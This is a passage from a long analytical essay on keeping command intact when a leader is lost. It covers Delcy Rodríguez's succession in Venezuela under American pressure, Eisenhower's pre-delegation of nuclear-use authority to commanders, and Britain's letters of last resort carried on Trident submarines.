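On 4 January The Atlantic published a warning from Trump that if Rodríguez did not do what was right, she would "pay a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro". bne IntelliNews reported in *Venezuela's Delcy Rodriguez extends olive branch to Trump in shift from defiance* (2026) that within a day of denouncing the raid, she invited Washington to work with her on "an agenda of cooperation". At her swearing-in she still spoke of the kidnapping of two heroes and promised not to rest until they were back. Ten days later she met the CIA director in Caracas for two hours.

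In March Rodríguez restored diplomatic relations with the United States. In a June speech, reported by Europa Press in *Delcy Rodríguez ve la captura de Maduro como un "punto de inflexión"* (2026), she called Maduro's capture on 3 January a turning point and the renewed relations the right path. That month Venezuela also supplied the intelligence for an American airstrike on its own territory that killed the leader of a criminal gang.

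Control of oil revenue gave Washington leverage that did not depend on further bombing. Under an arrangement officials described to Cortellessa, the United States receives the proceeds of most Venezuelan oil exports and releases them through Venezuelan banks as Caracas meets agreed conditions. The Venezuelan government depends on oil, so it can't refuse these terms for long and still meet its payroll. The proceeds first went into an American-controlled account in Qatar. Washington said in November that it had passed on more than $12 billion, according to El Espectador's *Venezuela habla de elecciones y salario, pero Delcy Rodríguez ignora eso*.

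Rodríguez also had personal reasons for caution. American drug investigators had labelled her a "priority target" in 2022, as the Associated Press reported in *Venezuelan leader Delcy Rodríguez has been on DEA's radar for years* (2026). Unlike many of Maduro's associates, she had not been indicted in the United States. Maduro's capture on 3 January had shown her what an indictment could lead to, though there is no public evidence that anyone used the investigators' file to threaten her.

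American influence also reached the military chain of command. Rodríguez took over the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, along with the powers to appoint ministers and promote senior officers. Three officials told Cortellessa that she consulted Rubio about her choice of defence minister. Officers who obeyed the new minister were obeying someone lawfully appointed by the head of state whom the court had named. Checking that an order was authentic would not have told them that a foreign government had a say in who gave it.

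Atahualpa's captors ruled through him, but Maduro stopped giving orders once he was in American hands, and the pressure moved to his successor, Rodríguez. A line of succession makes a captive's signature worthless by giving his powers to someone else, but it does not protect that person from later threats. Rodríguez was never a prisoner; she travelled, gave interviews and chaired her Cabinet, so a rule suspending captured leaders from office would not have applied to her.

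### A mandate without an end date

If the absence was temporary, Rodríguez's authority to fill in for the president ended on 3 July. Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026) had stated in March that after 180 days the absence had to count as permanent and an election had to follow within 30 days. But the text of Article 234 only gives the Assembly the power to decide, after 90 days, whether an absence is permanent. It doesn't state what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. Rodríguez's party controlled the Assembly and her brother presided over it.

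Rodríguez's interim mandate expired nine days after a double earthquake that killed thousands of people. Trade unions called protests against what they considered a usurpation of power, as MercoPress reported in *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). She stayed in office, and in November the legal group Acceso a la Justicia noted that the Assembly had still not ruled on the nature of Maduro's absence.

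Rodríguez had not appointed a vice president either, more than 300 days after taking over, according to Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?*. The line of succession had worked once, but if a second raid had taken her, nobody would have had a clear right to replace her, because the constitution lets the president of the Assembly take over only when a president-elect drops out before inauguration. The constitution also requires the vice president to countersign most presidential acts, so on a literal reading the vacancy casts doubt on much of what she has signed.

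In late October Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but gave no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). On 1 December she announced pardons for people involved in political violence and asked the opposition not to use the restructuring of the foreign debt as leverage. Her government had opened talks with the opposition under American pressure, but these excluded Machado for the time being, according to dnoticias.pt's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos em casos de violência política* (2026).

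### Three explanations

After the president was seized, Venezuela's army did not split, the ministries kept working, and the other factions accepted the new leader within two days. Defenders of the succession can cite this stability, but it is much less certain that the law produced it. Rodríguez, Cabello and Padrino López appeared together on television before the court had ruled. David Smilde, a sociologist who studies Venezuelan politics, expected them to stay united because they had all seen the value of doing so. The Americans had taken one man and left the rest of the leadership alive and in office, which is a mild test of any continuity plan. The court's order probably helped by giving the generals one person to endorse, but they might well have chosen the same person without it.

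There is better evidence that the succession gave Washington an intact government to pressure. The threats are on the record, and American and Venezuelan officials both described the control over oil money. James Story, a former American ambassador to Venezuela, told Cortellessa, "They are doing everything that we ask them to do." American officials had wanted this continuity. According to the Latin Times, which relayed reporting by The New York Times, they had debated since the previous summer how to remove Maduro without repeating the mistake made in Iraq of dismantling the state. If the government had broken up, Washington would have had to bargain with several armed factions or send in an occupying force. Instead, it could deal with one leader whom the ministries and the army obeyed.

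It is harder to measure how much of Rodríguez's conduct was due to coercion. She had favoured opening up the economy long before the raid, and she insists that the amnesty she sponsored in February was her own decision, but Cortellessa wrote that her government had enacted it at Rubio's behest. In August Trump announced that the United States had gained control of more than 65 billion barrels of Venezuelan oil reserves. Rodríguez told the Assembly on 1 December that the Venezuelan state retained control, as the Russian state outlet Noticias Latam reported in *El control de los hidrocarburos está en manos del Estado venezolano* (2026). Both had domestic audiences to please. Rodríguez also had some bargaining power, because Washington could not be sure that another leader would maintain the arrangement.

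Many Venezuelans suspect that Rodríguez helped to bring Maduro down. The Guardian reported in January that she and her brother had assured American and Qatari officials, through intermediaries, that they would cooperate once he was gone. According to Firstpost, the sources said the siblings had promised to work with whatever came afterwards but had not agreed to help remove him. The presidential palace stamped "fake" on an image of the article but did not address its substance, according to the Miami Herald. A source separately told CNN that Rodríguez had taken part in contacts with the United States through Doha, including discussions of a possible transfer of power. The Guardian also cited Reuters on earlier American talks with Cabello.

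Reports from several outlets with their own sources therefore support the claim that there were contacts and some promise of cooperation. But nearly all the sources are anonymous, and some had an interest in making the operation look well planned. No public evidence shows that Rodríguez helped with the raid itself, and Rubio's ultimatum suggests that any understanding was too loose for the Americans to rely on.

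If the vice president had reached an understanding with the attackers beforehand, she would look less like a victim of coercion, but the case would expose another weakness in succession law. Because the constitution publicly names the vice president as next in line, an attacker who plans to remove a president knows months ahead who will replace him and can sound that person out, offer terms, and decide whom to leave alive.

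## Advance authority for American commanders to use nuclear weapons

A line of succession protects a country only if the new president can reach the armed forces in time. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack, and the president had no quick, reliable way to send nuclear orders to distant forces. Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave named commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called pre-delegation. Scholars learned of his instructions in the early 1980s, but the government released none of the text until 1998 and still withholds parts of it.

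### Truman's rule

The rule that Eisenhower relaxed was only about ten years old. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the army expected to have a third bomb ready within days. Harry Truman told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). In 1948 his National Security Council made it formal policy that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons.

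Truman wanted to restrain the military, and told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The weapons had no locks at the time, so he also kept them in the custody of a civilian commission. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the usual argument for presidential control later reversed, and defenders of presidential control now say that a single decision-maker can respond quickly enough to a surprise attack.

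### From air defence to retaliation

In February 1956 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him. He suggested that the commander would surely use every weapon he had. In April he approved the first advance authorisation, which let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

On 22 May 1957 President Eisenhower greatly broadened commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons. It now also covered defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese forces, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. A week earlier two State Department officials had advised the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to accept the part that covered Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force (Smith and Bowie,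 1957, *Use of Nuclear Weapons*).

Commanders gained no new power from the 1957 authorisation until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them, and Eisenhower had approved the result. One dispute was whether commanders stationed in allied countries had to respect American agreements with the host government. Eisenhower decided that they did, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, in which the council's executive secretary, James Lay, analysed the 1958 draft. Eisenhower approved general instructions in early 1959 and went on revising them until May 1960. In late 1959 he also approved separate versions for individual commanders.

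### What the 1959 instructions required

The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command all held advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001) writes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that others did too. The secretary of defence could also order retaliation if nobody could reach the president or his successors. The 1957 authorisation allowed delegation no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. In December 1958 Eisenhower insisted that officers at that level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, should not receive the authority without his specific approval.

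The 1958 draft required a major attack, which it defined as an assault so large that it posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or its major forces. Attacks on major American forces abroad counted only if the enemy evidently meant to make them "militarily ineffective" (National Security Archive, 2001). The attack did not have to be nuclear. If the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons.

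Some of the examples in the draft were looser than the definition, such as a single submarine trying to enter a major American port while submerged. A commander could also assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

Commanders could use nuclear weapons in defence only when time and circumstances "clearly" ruled out a decision by the president or someone entitled to act for him. The test for retaliation was stricter. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the partly declassified version for Strategic Air Command, assumed that the president would know as much about an attack as the Defense Department did. He would therefore give the order himself unless he and the responsible defence officials could not communicate. The commander needed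 confirmation, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had happened, and had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

The Atlantic version, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, contains a more worrying rule, which treated a loss of communication as evidence of an attack. The commander had to identify all possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. Censors removed the surrounding passages, so it is unclear how much other evidence he needed.

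A commander who had decided to act kept his authority only until he could communicate with the president or a lawful stand-in, and he could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity". The Atlantic commander also had to warn any bomber crews he sent to retaliate that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

The clearest short account of how these conditions fitted together is in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. McGeorge Bundy, Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wrote it in September 1964, when the rules were still basically Eisenhower's.

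| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space, while it is under way | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
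| Nuclear attack on the United States, in retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The restriction in the last row was meant to stop a battle in Germany from automatically becoming a war between the two homelands, but it may have been weaker in practice than Bundy's summary suggests. The 1958 draft let commanders strike all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory, and Lay warned that with long-range weapons this could amount to retaliation. Either someone tightened the wording before Eisenhower approved it, or Bundy simplified it in his summary.

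### What the censors still withhold

The three commanders' versions that the State Department published are missing whole pages and most of the text on operational limits. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* is missing even its subject line. The version for Strategic Air Command sets out when its commander could retaliate without orders, but the sentence breaks off before describing what he could then do. The general instructions, which the government released in 2001, fill some of these gaps. Burr believes the Defense Department withheld the rest on the grounds that it related to war plans still in effect.

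The released text shows who could use nuclear weapons and roughly when, but not how a commander was to confirm an attack or which of his staff knew that he had this power.

### Why Eisenhower agreed, and what he feared

Eisenhower thought that using nuclear weapons against purely military targets, high in the air or far out at sea, was much less serious than using them against cities. This is why the instructions in the first two rows of the table gave commanders the most freedom. He also believed that Soviet leaders would not knowingly choose their own destruction, and Burr argues that this belief let him tolerate the risks.

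Eisenhower worried more about the wording than the principle. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". In November 1959 he wrote that the text must not give commanders "license", and he wanted the deputy defence secretary to meet them to make sure they all understood it the same way. The instructions required each commander to ensure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

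Dulles feared that if the instructions leaked, allied governments might restrict American weapons on their soil or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the document and that each would have to certify he had shown it to nobody else.

### Ellsberg's account of the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command in the Pacific in 1959 and 1960 as an analyst for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the air force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that officers in Hawaii told him of a letter from Eisenhower to their commander, Admiral Harry Felt, allowing Felt to use nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Washington. This happened for part of almost every day. Ellsberg also learned that Felt had given similar authority to commanders below him, because they often lost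 contact with Hawaii. At a remote air base in South Korea, the major in charge told Ellsberg he might send his aircraft off without orders if he believed an attack had begun.

This is one man's recollection, published more than fifty years later, and much of it is second-hand. The declassified papers support its general outline. Secret advance authority existed while officials denied it, and under the 1957 authorisation it could be delegated to numbered fleets, which would have included the Seventh Fleet in the western Pacific. By 1968 Pacific Command was one of four commands with written rules for passing on the commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable.

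The documents don't confirm the more alarming details. The National Security Archive's 1998 collection includes instructions for the Atlantic, Europe and Strategic Air Command but none for the Pacific, and it has no order from Felt to his subordinates. If Felt delegated his authority without asking permission, he probably broke Eisenhower's rule. Daily radio failures alone would not have authorized him to act, because the instructions also required a major attack. The major in South Korea was describing what he might do on his own initiative, and no written limit on delegation could prevent that.

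### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

On 19 January 1961, the day before John Kennedy took office, Eisenhower and his aide Andrew Goodpaster showed him the president's emergency satchel. It held a book of the advance authorisations, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). Eleven days later, in a memorandum quoted by Knight-Boyle, Kennedy's adviser Bundy warned him that an officer facing a large Soviet military move who had lost contact with the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust" by himself. Ellsberg wrote that he had briefed Bundy early that year, so Bundy's warning may not independently support Ellsberg's account.

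The instructions stayed in force under Kennedy, including during the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander would mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson did.

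By then the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. According to a military aide's notes of Johnson's briefing that month, if nobody could reach the president, the decision would pass to the vice president, or to McNamara, the secretary of defence, if there was no vice president. The vice presidency was still vacant after Kennedy's assassination, so if Johnson had died in an attack, the Speaker of the House would have had the legal claim to be commander in chief while the armed forces expected orders from McNamara.

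During that year's election campaign, Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, talked publicly about delegation, and Johnson said in a Seattle speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and left him open to "the charge of deception". He advised Johnson to admit that instructions existed for some very specialised emergencies, but Johnson never corrected the record.

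On 14 October 1968, in a break from meetings about Vietnam, Johnson's advisers asked him to revise Furtherance. The defence secretary, Clark Clifford, described it as covering cases in which the president "has been killed or cannot be found". The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting with the President* (1968) record three changes:

- The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. Under the new ones the response could be limited, and it would go to only one of the two countries.
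- The response to a conventional attack would be conventional.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. The new one was a summary of American nuclear agreements with other countries.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said, "This was dangerous." All the service chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

The old rule on China meant that the United States might have attacked a country that had done nothing. Bundy's 1964 summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union as a target for retaliation, so either he left China out or the war plans had widened what the instructions allowed. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) thinks the instructions lacked an explicit order to spare China. According to History News Network, a document released later indicates that if the president went missing in a surprise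 Soviet attack, American forces would have struck every country in the Soviet and Chinese bloc except Yugoslavia.

Under the old response, which Burr calls "automatic", a commander still had to judge that the conditions were met and give the order. The change on conventional attacks, which Burr calls an implicit policy of no first use, bound only commanders acting without a president. A living president could still use nuclear weapons first.

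### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to prevent a nuclear explosion unless someone enters the right code. The idea gained support after members of Congress visited European bases in 1960 and saw allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* includes a June 1962 memorandum on such links for weapons assigned to NATO. By March 1963, work on the links had the highest national priority.

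In 1959 the weapons under a delegated commander's control would work for anyone trained to use them, so he could use them once he had written permission. After locks were fitted, he also needed the code. If only Washington held it, destroying Washington would leave him unable to use the weapons. If he had a copy at his headquarters, he could still act without the president, but a pilot or base commander below him could not. Locks therefore gave better protection against the major in South Korea than against Felt.

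Strategic Air Command's bombers mostly had no coded locks into the 1970s. Its Minuteman missiles did get a coded launch control, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the command had set the code to eight zeros for years so that it would not delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair is right, the code did not restrain the people it was meant to restrain.

Missile submarines were the last exception. Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997 a crew that had lost contact with higher command was technically able to launch its missiles without a code from outside. The navy argued that a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio and hard for an outsider to break into. Such a crew could launch but had no authority to do so, the reverse of a commander who has delegated authority but no code. Britain, which had the same difficulty reaching its submarines, put written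 instructions on board.

### The present position

The Defense Department's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy stated that "the President remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". That authority rests on long-standing policy and on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president doesn't have to consult anyone or get anyone's agreement before giving the order, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War* explains. Military staff prepare strike options in advance, lawyers review them, and an aide carrying them stays close to the president at all times.

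The authority belongs to the office, so it passes to whoever lawfully holds the president's powers. A vice president would acquire it at once, and an aide with a duplicate satchel already travels with the vice president. The public doesn't know how the armed forces would recognise a Cabinet secretary further down the line as commander in chief, or how quickly that secretary could give an order. The public also doesn't know whether the secretary of defence could still act for a missing president, as the planners of 1964 assumed.

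Sources disagree about whether any pre-delegation survives. Knight-Boyle concludes that presidents gradually cut it back and then abolished it. The last formal authority she identifies, which ended in 1992, allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons against an attack, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded all American strategic nuclear forces, told her in July 2025 that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

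Other evidence is less definite. When the first documents came out in 1998, the White House declined to comment, and other sources told reporters that some elements of pre-delegation still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public still did not know whether pre-delegation had survived or plans to keep successors alive had replaced it. Kehler was in a position to know, and improved communications make his account plausible. But a retired officer could not reveal a secret arrangement even if one existed, and the government has published nothing that rules out instructions prepared only for wartime use.

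### For and against

Supporters of pre-delegation argue that it removes an enemy's incentive to kill the president, because commanders could still retaliate with nuclear weapons if Washington were destroyed. It may also reduce the pressure on a president to launch as soon as radar shows incoming missiles. If retaliation doesn't depend on his survival, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

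The secrecy of the arrangement weakens the argument from deterrence, because an enemy can't be deterred by instructions he has never heard of. Eisenhower seems to have seen this, since he once considered stating publicly that he had taken the measures necessary "to enable our major forces to defend themselves", according to Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. A supporter of delegation can reply that Soviet planners would have suspected some such arrangement anyway, and that their uncertainty was enough to make a strike on the president a bad gamble. That is reasonable, but it means that a country could get much of the benefit without delegating anything, by staying silent about whether it had.

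The case against advance authority rests on the "never" side of the always/never dilemma. Each extra person with authority can make a mistake or be deceived, and a delegated commander would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons when his information was worst. McNamara's example of an accidental explosion is hard to answer, because the accident could disrupt the communications the commander needed to check what had happened.

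Defenders of this delegation can point to the small number of commanders involved, the strict conditions, and the absence of any known misuse between 1957 and 1992. The absence of known misuse is weak evidence of safety, however. On the invented figures in the first section, seven commanders would have had about a 78% chance of getting through 35 years without an incident. The actual commanders were also never tested by a major attack combined with a loss of contact.

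The strongest objection to delegation is probably that there is a better way to get the same protection. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) proposes building a command system that can survive an attack, so that lawful leaders can order retaliation afterwards without rushing. Eisenhower delegated largely because he had no such system, and his successors needed delegation less as warning and communications improved. Supporters can answer that nobody can test a command system against a real nuclear attack, and that delegation would still work if the system failed. The weight of this answer depends on how likely such a failure is, and the information needed to judge that is secret.

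Even at its broadest, American pre-delegation was meant to deal with destruction from an attack. Clifford's description included a president who "cannot be found", so pre-delegation might have covered one whom an enemy had seized and hidden, but only during a major attack. If the captors then put him on the telephone, the commander's emergency authority would have ended, because under the 1959 instructions it lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president. None of the released passages makes an exception for a president speaking under duress.

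## Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, and has had at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Each submarine carries a sealed letter, handwritten by the prime minister in peacetime, that tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister can therefore make the decision in advance, whereas Eisenhower's instructions let American commanders decide for themselves in an emergency.

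### Writing, storing and destroying the letters

When Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024, he could expect a briefing on the damage a Trident missile can do, according to Jersey Evening Post's *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*. The cabinet secretary, who is the country's most senior civil servant, and the chief of the defence staff would brief him in a secure room. He would then receive paper and envelopes and write the letters alone. Charles Guthrie, who briefed Tony Blair in 1997, recalled that Blair "went quite quiet", according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*.

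The prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each submarine. Each letter stays on board in a safe inside another safe. After a change of prime minister, the Cabinet Office destroys the old letters unread. How it destroys them does not seem to be public.

Nobody can replace a submarine's letter while the submarine is at sea, so Britain's last order could come from a prime minister who has already left office. Blair was annoyed to learn that one submarine had sailed shortly before he took office with a letter from his predecessor, John Major, according to *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Patrols in 2022 lasted about 130 days, so Liz Truss, who was prime minister for 50 days that year, may never have had a letter at sea. When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the submarine on patrol presumably still carried Starmer's letter.

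### The nuclear deputies

Several people would have to die or lose contact before a captain opened the letter. Britain has no legal line of succession like the American one, so the prime minister names nuclear deputies, ministers who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons in his place. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a defence blog post that quotes declassified files, traces the idea of deputies to a review around 1961. At that time, a prime minister visiting Africa or Australia might have been a week from home and without a secure telephone. Officials also planned for shorter gaps in contact, and made sure the prime minister's driver carried coins for roadside telephones.

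A brief that officials prepared in 1983, in case that year's election produced a new prime minister, set out a longer chain:

| Who could order the submarines to fire | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Cabinet Office briefing room | Normally |
| First deputy | Whitehall | The prime minister was unavoidably absent |
| Second deputy | Naval headquarters at Northwood, near London | Contact with the first two was lost |
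| Senior surviving minister | With one of several dispersed groups | London was destroyed and the first three were dead |
| Nobody: the captain follows the prime minister's letter | At sea | No organised government was left |

The dispersed groups, code-named PEBBLE, were small teams of ministers and officials who would leave London before a nuclear attack. Each could serve as the core of a new government. In peacetime, officials did not tell ministers that they had been chosen.

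In the air force, by contrast, the head of Strike Command could order retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach any political authority. His bombers had to take off to survive and could not stay in the air for long. Submarines could wait for orders, which reduced the need for pre-delegation. The 1983 brief explained that the fleet's commander did not need the same power because an enemy could not find the submarines.

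The current rules are broadly similar, according to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), a description of the British command system. John Gower commanded two submarines and was later the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command, but he used only information that was already public. He writes that in a crisis the prime minister may nominate deputies, who can make the decision if the prime minister dies. The armed forces have no formal part in the decision beyond advising on whether an option is feasible.

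### The four reported instructions

Most accounts list four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under the command of an ally, usually the United States or Australia. This list is often repeated, but there is less evidence for it than the repetition suggests.

The historian Peter Hennessy gave an early version of the options in 1996, when he said the captain would have to decide "whether to launch the missiles, or go off to New Zealand" (Bevins, 1996, *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie*). The standard list of four options is usually credited to *The Human Button*, a BBC radio programme that Hennessy presented in December 2008 with the Cabinet Office's cooperation. In 2016 the Guardian reported that the options "are said to include" retaliating, using one's own judgement, going to Australia and joining the United States "if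 it is still there". That version lists Australia and the United States separately and leaves out an order not to retaliate.

In July 2026 a newsletter asked the Ministry of Defence for any documents showing whether the options included the four that the Guardian had named. The ministry searched and replied on 16 July that it held none (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). It said the Cabinet Office administers the letters and suggested asking there.

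The reply does not show that the list is wrong. Gower writes that Cabinet Office staff give each new prime minister an "options briefing" on the last-resort procedure, so some list of options probably exists, but in another department. The Cabinet Office keeps its papers closed, and the National Archives' catalogue entry *Arrangements for briefing a new Prime Minister* shows that the department still holds a companion file of draft nuclear briefs from 1983. In any case, a prime minister who writes alone and by hand could combine the options or write something else.

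Nobody will be able to settle the question by reading the letters. The ministry said in 2015 that it keeps each letter only until a later version replaces it, and the Cabinet Office said it held none from earlier prime ministers.

James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, came closest to revealing his choice. He said if he had felt it necessary to use the weapons, "then I would have done it". In another interview, which Bevins quoted, he said only that he would have taken "whatever decision was appropriate". Forces News claims that Major, Blair and Gordon Brown told the BBC they had ruled out nuclear strikes on civilian targets. This is probably a mistake, since Naval Gazing and Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* name Callaghan as the only prime minister to have given any indication of his choice.

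### Judging from silence

Under the 1983 brief, the captain of a Polaris missile submarine could open an envelope from the commander-in-chief of the fleet if there were indications of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all Polaris and other naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. Instructions inside set out when he could open a second envelope, from the prime minister, which contained the final order.

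The present conditions are secret. Gower describes a "most complex and exhaustive process" that has many stages and takes considerable time. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* reports a rumour that the wait is a few days.

The captain can't easily check by asking, because a missile submarine on patrol listens but does not transmit, as a signal could reveal its position. Gower writes that the submarine would break silence only if it could no longer be relied on as a deterrent.

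Naval silence alone is weak evidence of an attack, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that silences Britain, and a 1 in 100 chance that every naval broadcast fails for four hours for a harmless reason. A captain who hears nothing from the navy for four hours should put the chance of an attack at about 1%. If he can't pick up any British civilian stations either, and they would also be silent in only one in a thousand harmless naval failures, the chance of an attack rises to about 91%.

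This result no longer holds if the two silences can have the same cause. If one harmless silence in ten comes from a fault in the submarine's own receiving equipment, which would cut off every station at once, the chance of an attack is only about 9%. Trying more British stations would hardly change that figure, but picking up a foreign one would raise it to more than 90% again by showing that the equipment worked. All these figures assume that no enemy is jamming or faking the broadcasts, and they would be much higher in a war that had already turned nuclear.

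The most famous check is whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, is still on the air. In the preface to a 1996 book, Hennessy wrote that this was a captain's final test of whether Britain still existed. If the captain could not hear the programme for "a highly secret number of days", he would open his orders. Hennessy did not say who had told him this.

Hennessy had excellent contacts. Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) notes that he was allowed to watch a launch drill on board a submarine for *The Human Button*. But the conditions in the 1983 brief mention only naval broadcasts, so we have only his word for the Radio 4 test. Forces News repeats a later story that submarines went on alert in 2004 when Radio 4 was off the air for 15 minutes. That story fits badly with a test that lasts for days. Naval Gazing reports that the BBC closed Radio 4's long-wave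 service in the summer of 2026. If captains did rely on that signal, the navy has presumably found a substitute.

### Whether a crew can fire without a code

Ministers have avoided telling Parliament whether British submarines have mechanisms to stop a captain from firing on his own initiative. Hansard (1978), the parliamentary record, shows that when a member asked about this, Fred Mulley, the defence secretary, answered that "stringent measures" kept the weapons under "the closest political control". His answer described the rules but not the mechanisms. In Hansard (1995), Lord Henley, a minister, declined to discuss command arrangements in detail when asked whether Britain's Trident missiles would have permissive action links, the coded locks on American weapons.

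UK Defence Journal reports that the government disclosed in 2007 that its weapons had no such locks, and that a captain with his crew's support can launch without receiving a code. Gower also writes that there are no such links, "either physical or electronic", because of the last-resort policy, and that each submarine evidently sails with all the information it needs to fire. A crew can therefore almost certainly fire without any code from ashore. The statement of a former official with Gower's responsibilities is better evidence of this than the existence of the letters, because a prime minister could seal a launch code in the envelope.

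In place of a code, Britain relies on procedures that need several people:

1. The prime minister authenticates the order, and from then on two operators handle it together at every stage.
2. On the submarine, two officers check and decode it, using two separate sets of codes that match those used in the prime minister's presence. Neither officer is the captain.
3. The captain can't fire until the executive officer and the weapon engineer have opened two safes, to which they hold the keys.

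The missiles have had no targets loaded since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire. A rogue captain would therefore need time to prepare and his officers' help. Naval Gazing argues that even if several officers conspired, other crew members would stop them. That seems likely, though it depends on the crew realising that the order was false.

In a last-resort launch, the crew would have no message to decode, only the letter. Since the prime minister has told nobody what he wrote, nobody ashore could tell if someone had replaced the letter before the submarine sailed. The only protections against a forgery are the handwriting and the security around the envelope.

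The captain may also be legally responsible for what he fires at. In Democrat Online's *Hand on the button sub chiefs ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack* (2020), Gower dismissed the idea that captains who launched a first strike on orders would be at legal risk. Robert Forsyth, another former submarine officer, replied that a captain who obeyed without question could be guilty of a war crime. In evidence quoted by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Lord West, a former head of the navy, told a Commons committee that the captain does not know the target, yet international law would hold him responsible as the man who says "go". These disputes concerned orders from a working government. A captain whose letter told him to use his own judgement would be at greater legal risk, since he would choose the target himself.

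### Whether secrecy deters

Gower argues that the letters deter an enemy because it can never rule out retaliation, whatever the prime minister has written. Secret pre-delegation deters through the same uncertainty, and even a small chance of retaliation may be enough. In 2010 Britain set a limit of 40 warheads per submarine, and a one-in-ten chance of being hit by 40 warheads would probably outweigh anything an enemy could gain by destroying London.

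The same argument removes much of the reason for ordering retaliation. By the time a captain opens the letter, deterrence has failed, and firing would mostly kill people who had no part in the attack. A prime minister's secret order not to retaliate would not weaken deterrence unless it leaked, which answers the usual defence of retaliation, that a threat works only if someone is prepared to carry it out.

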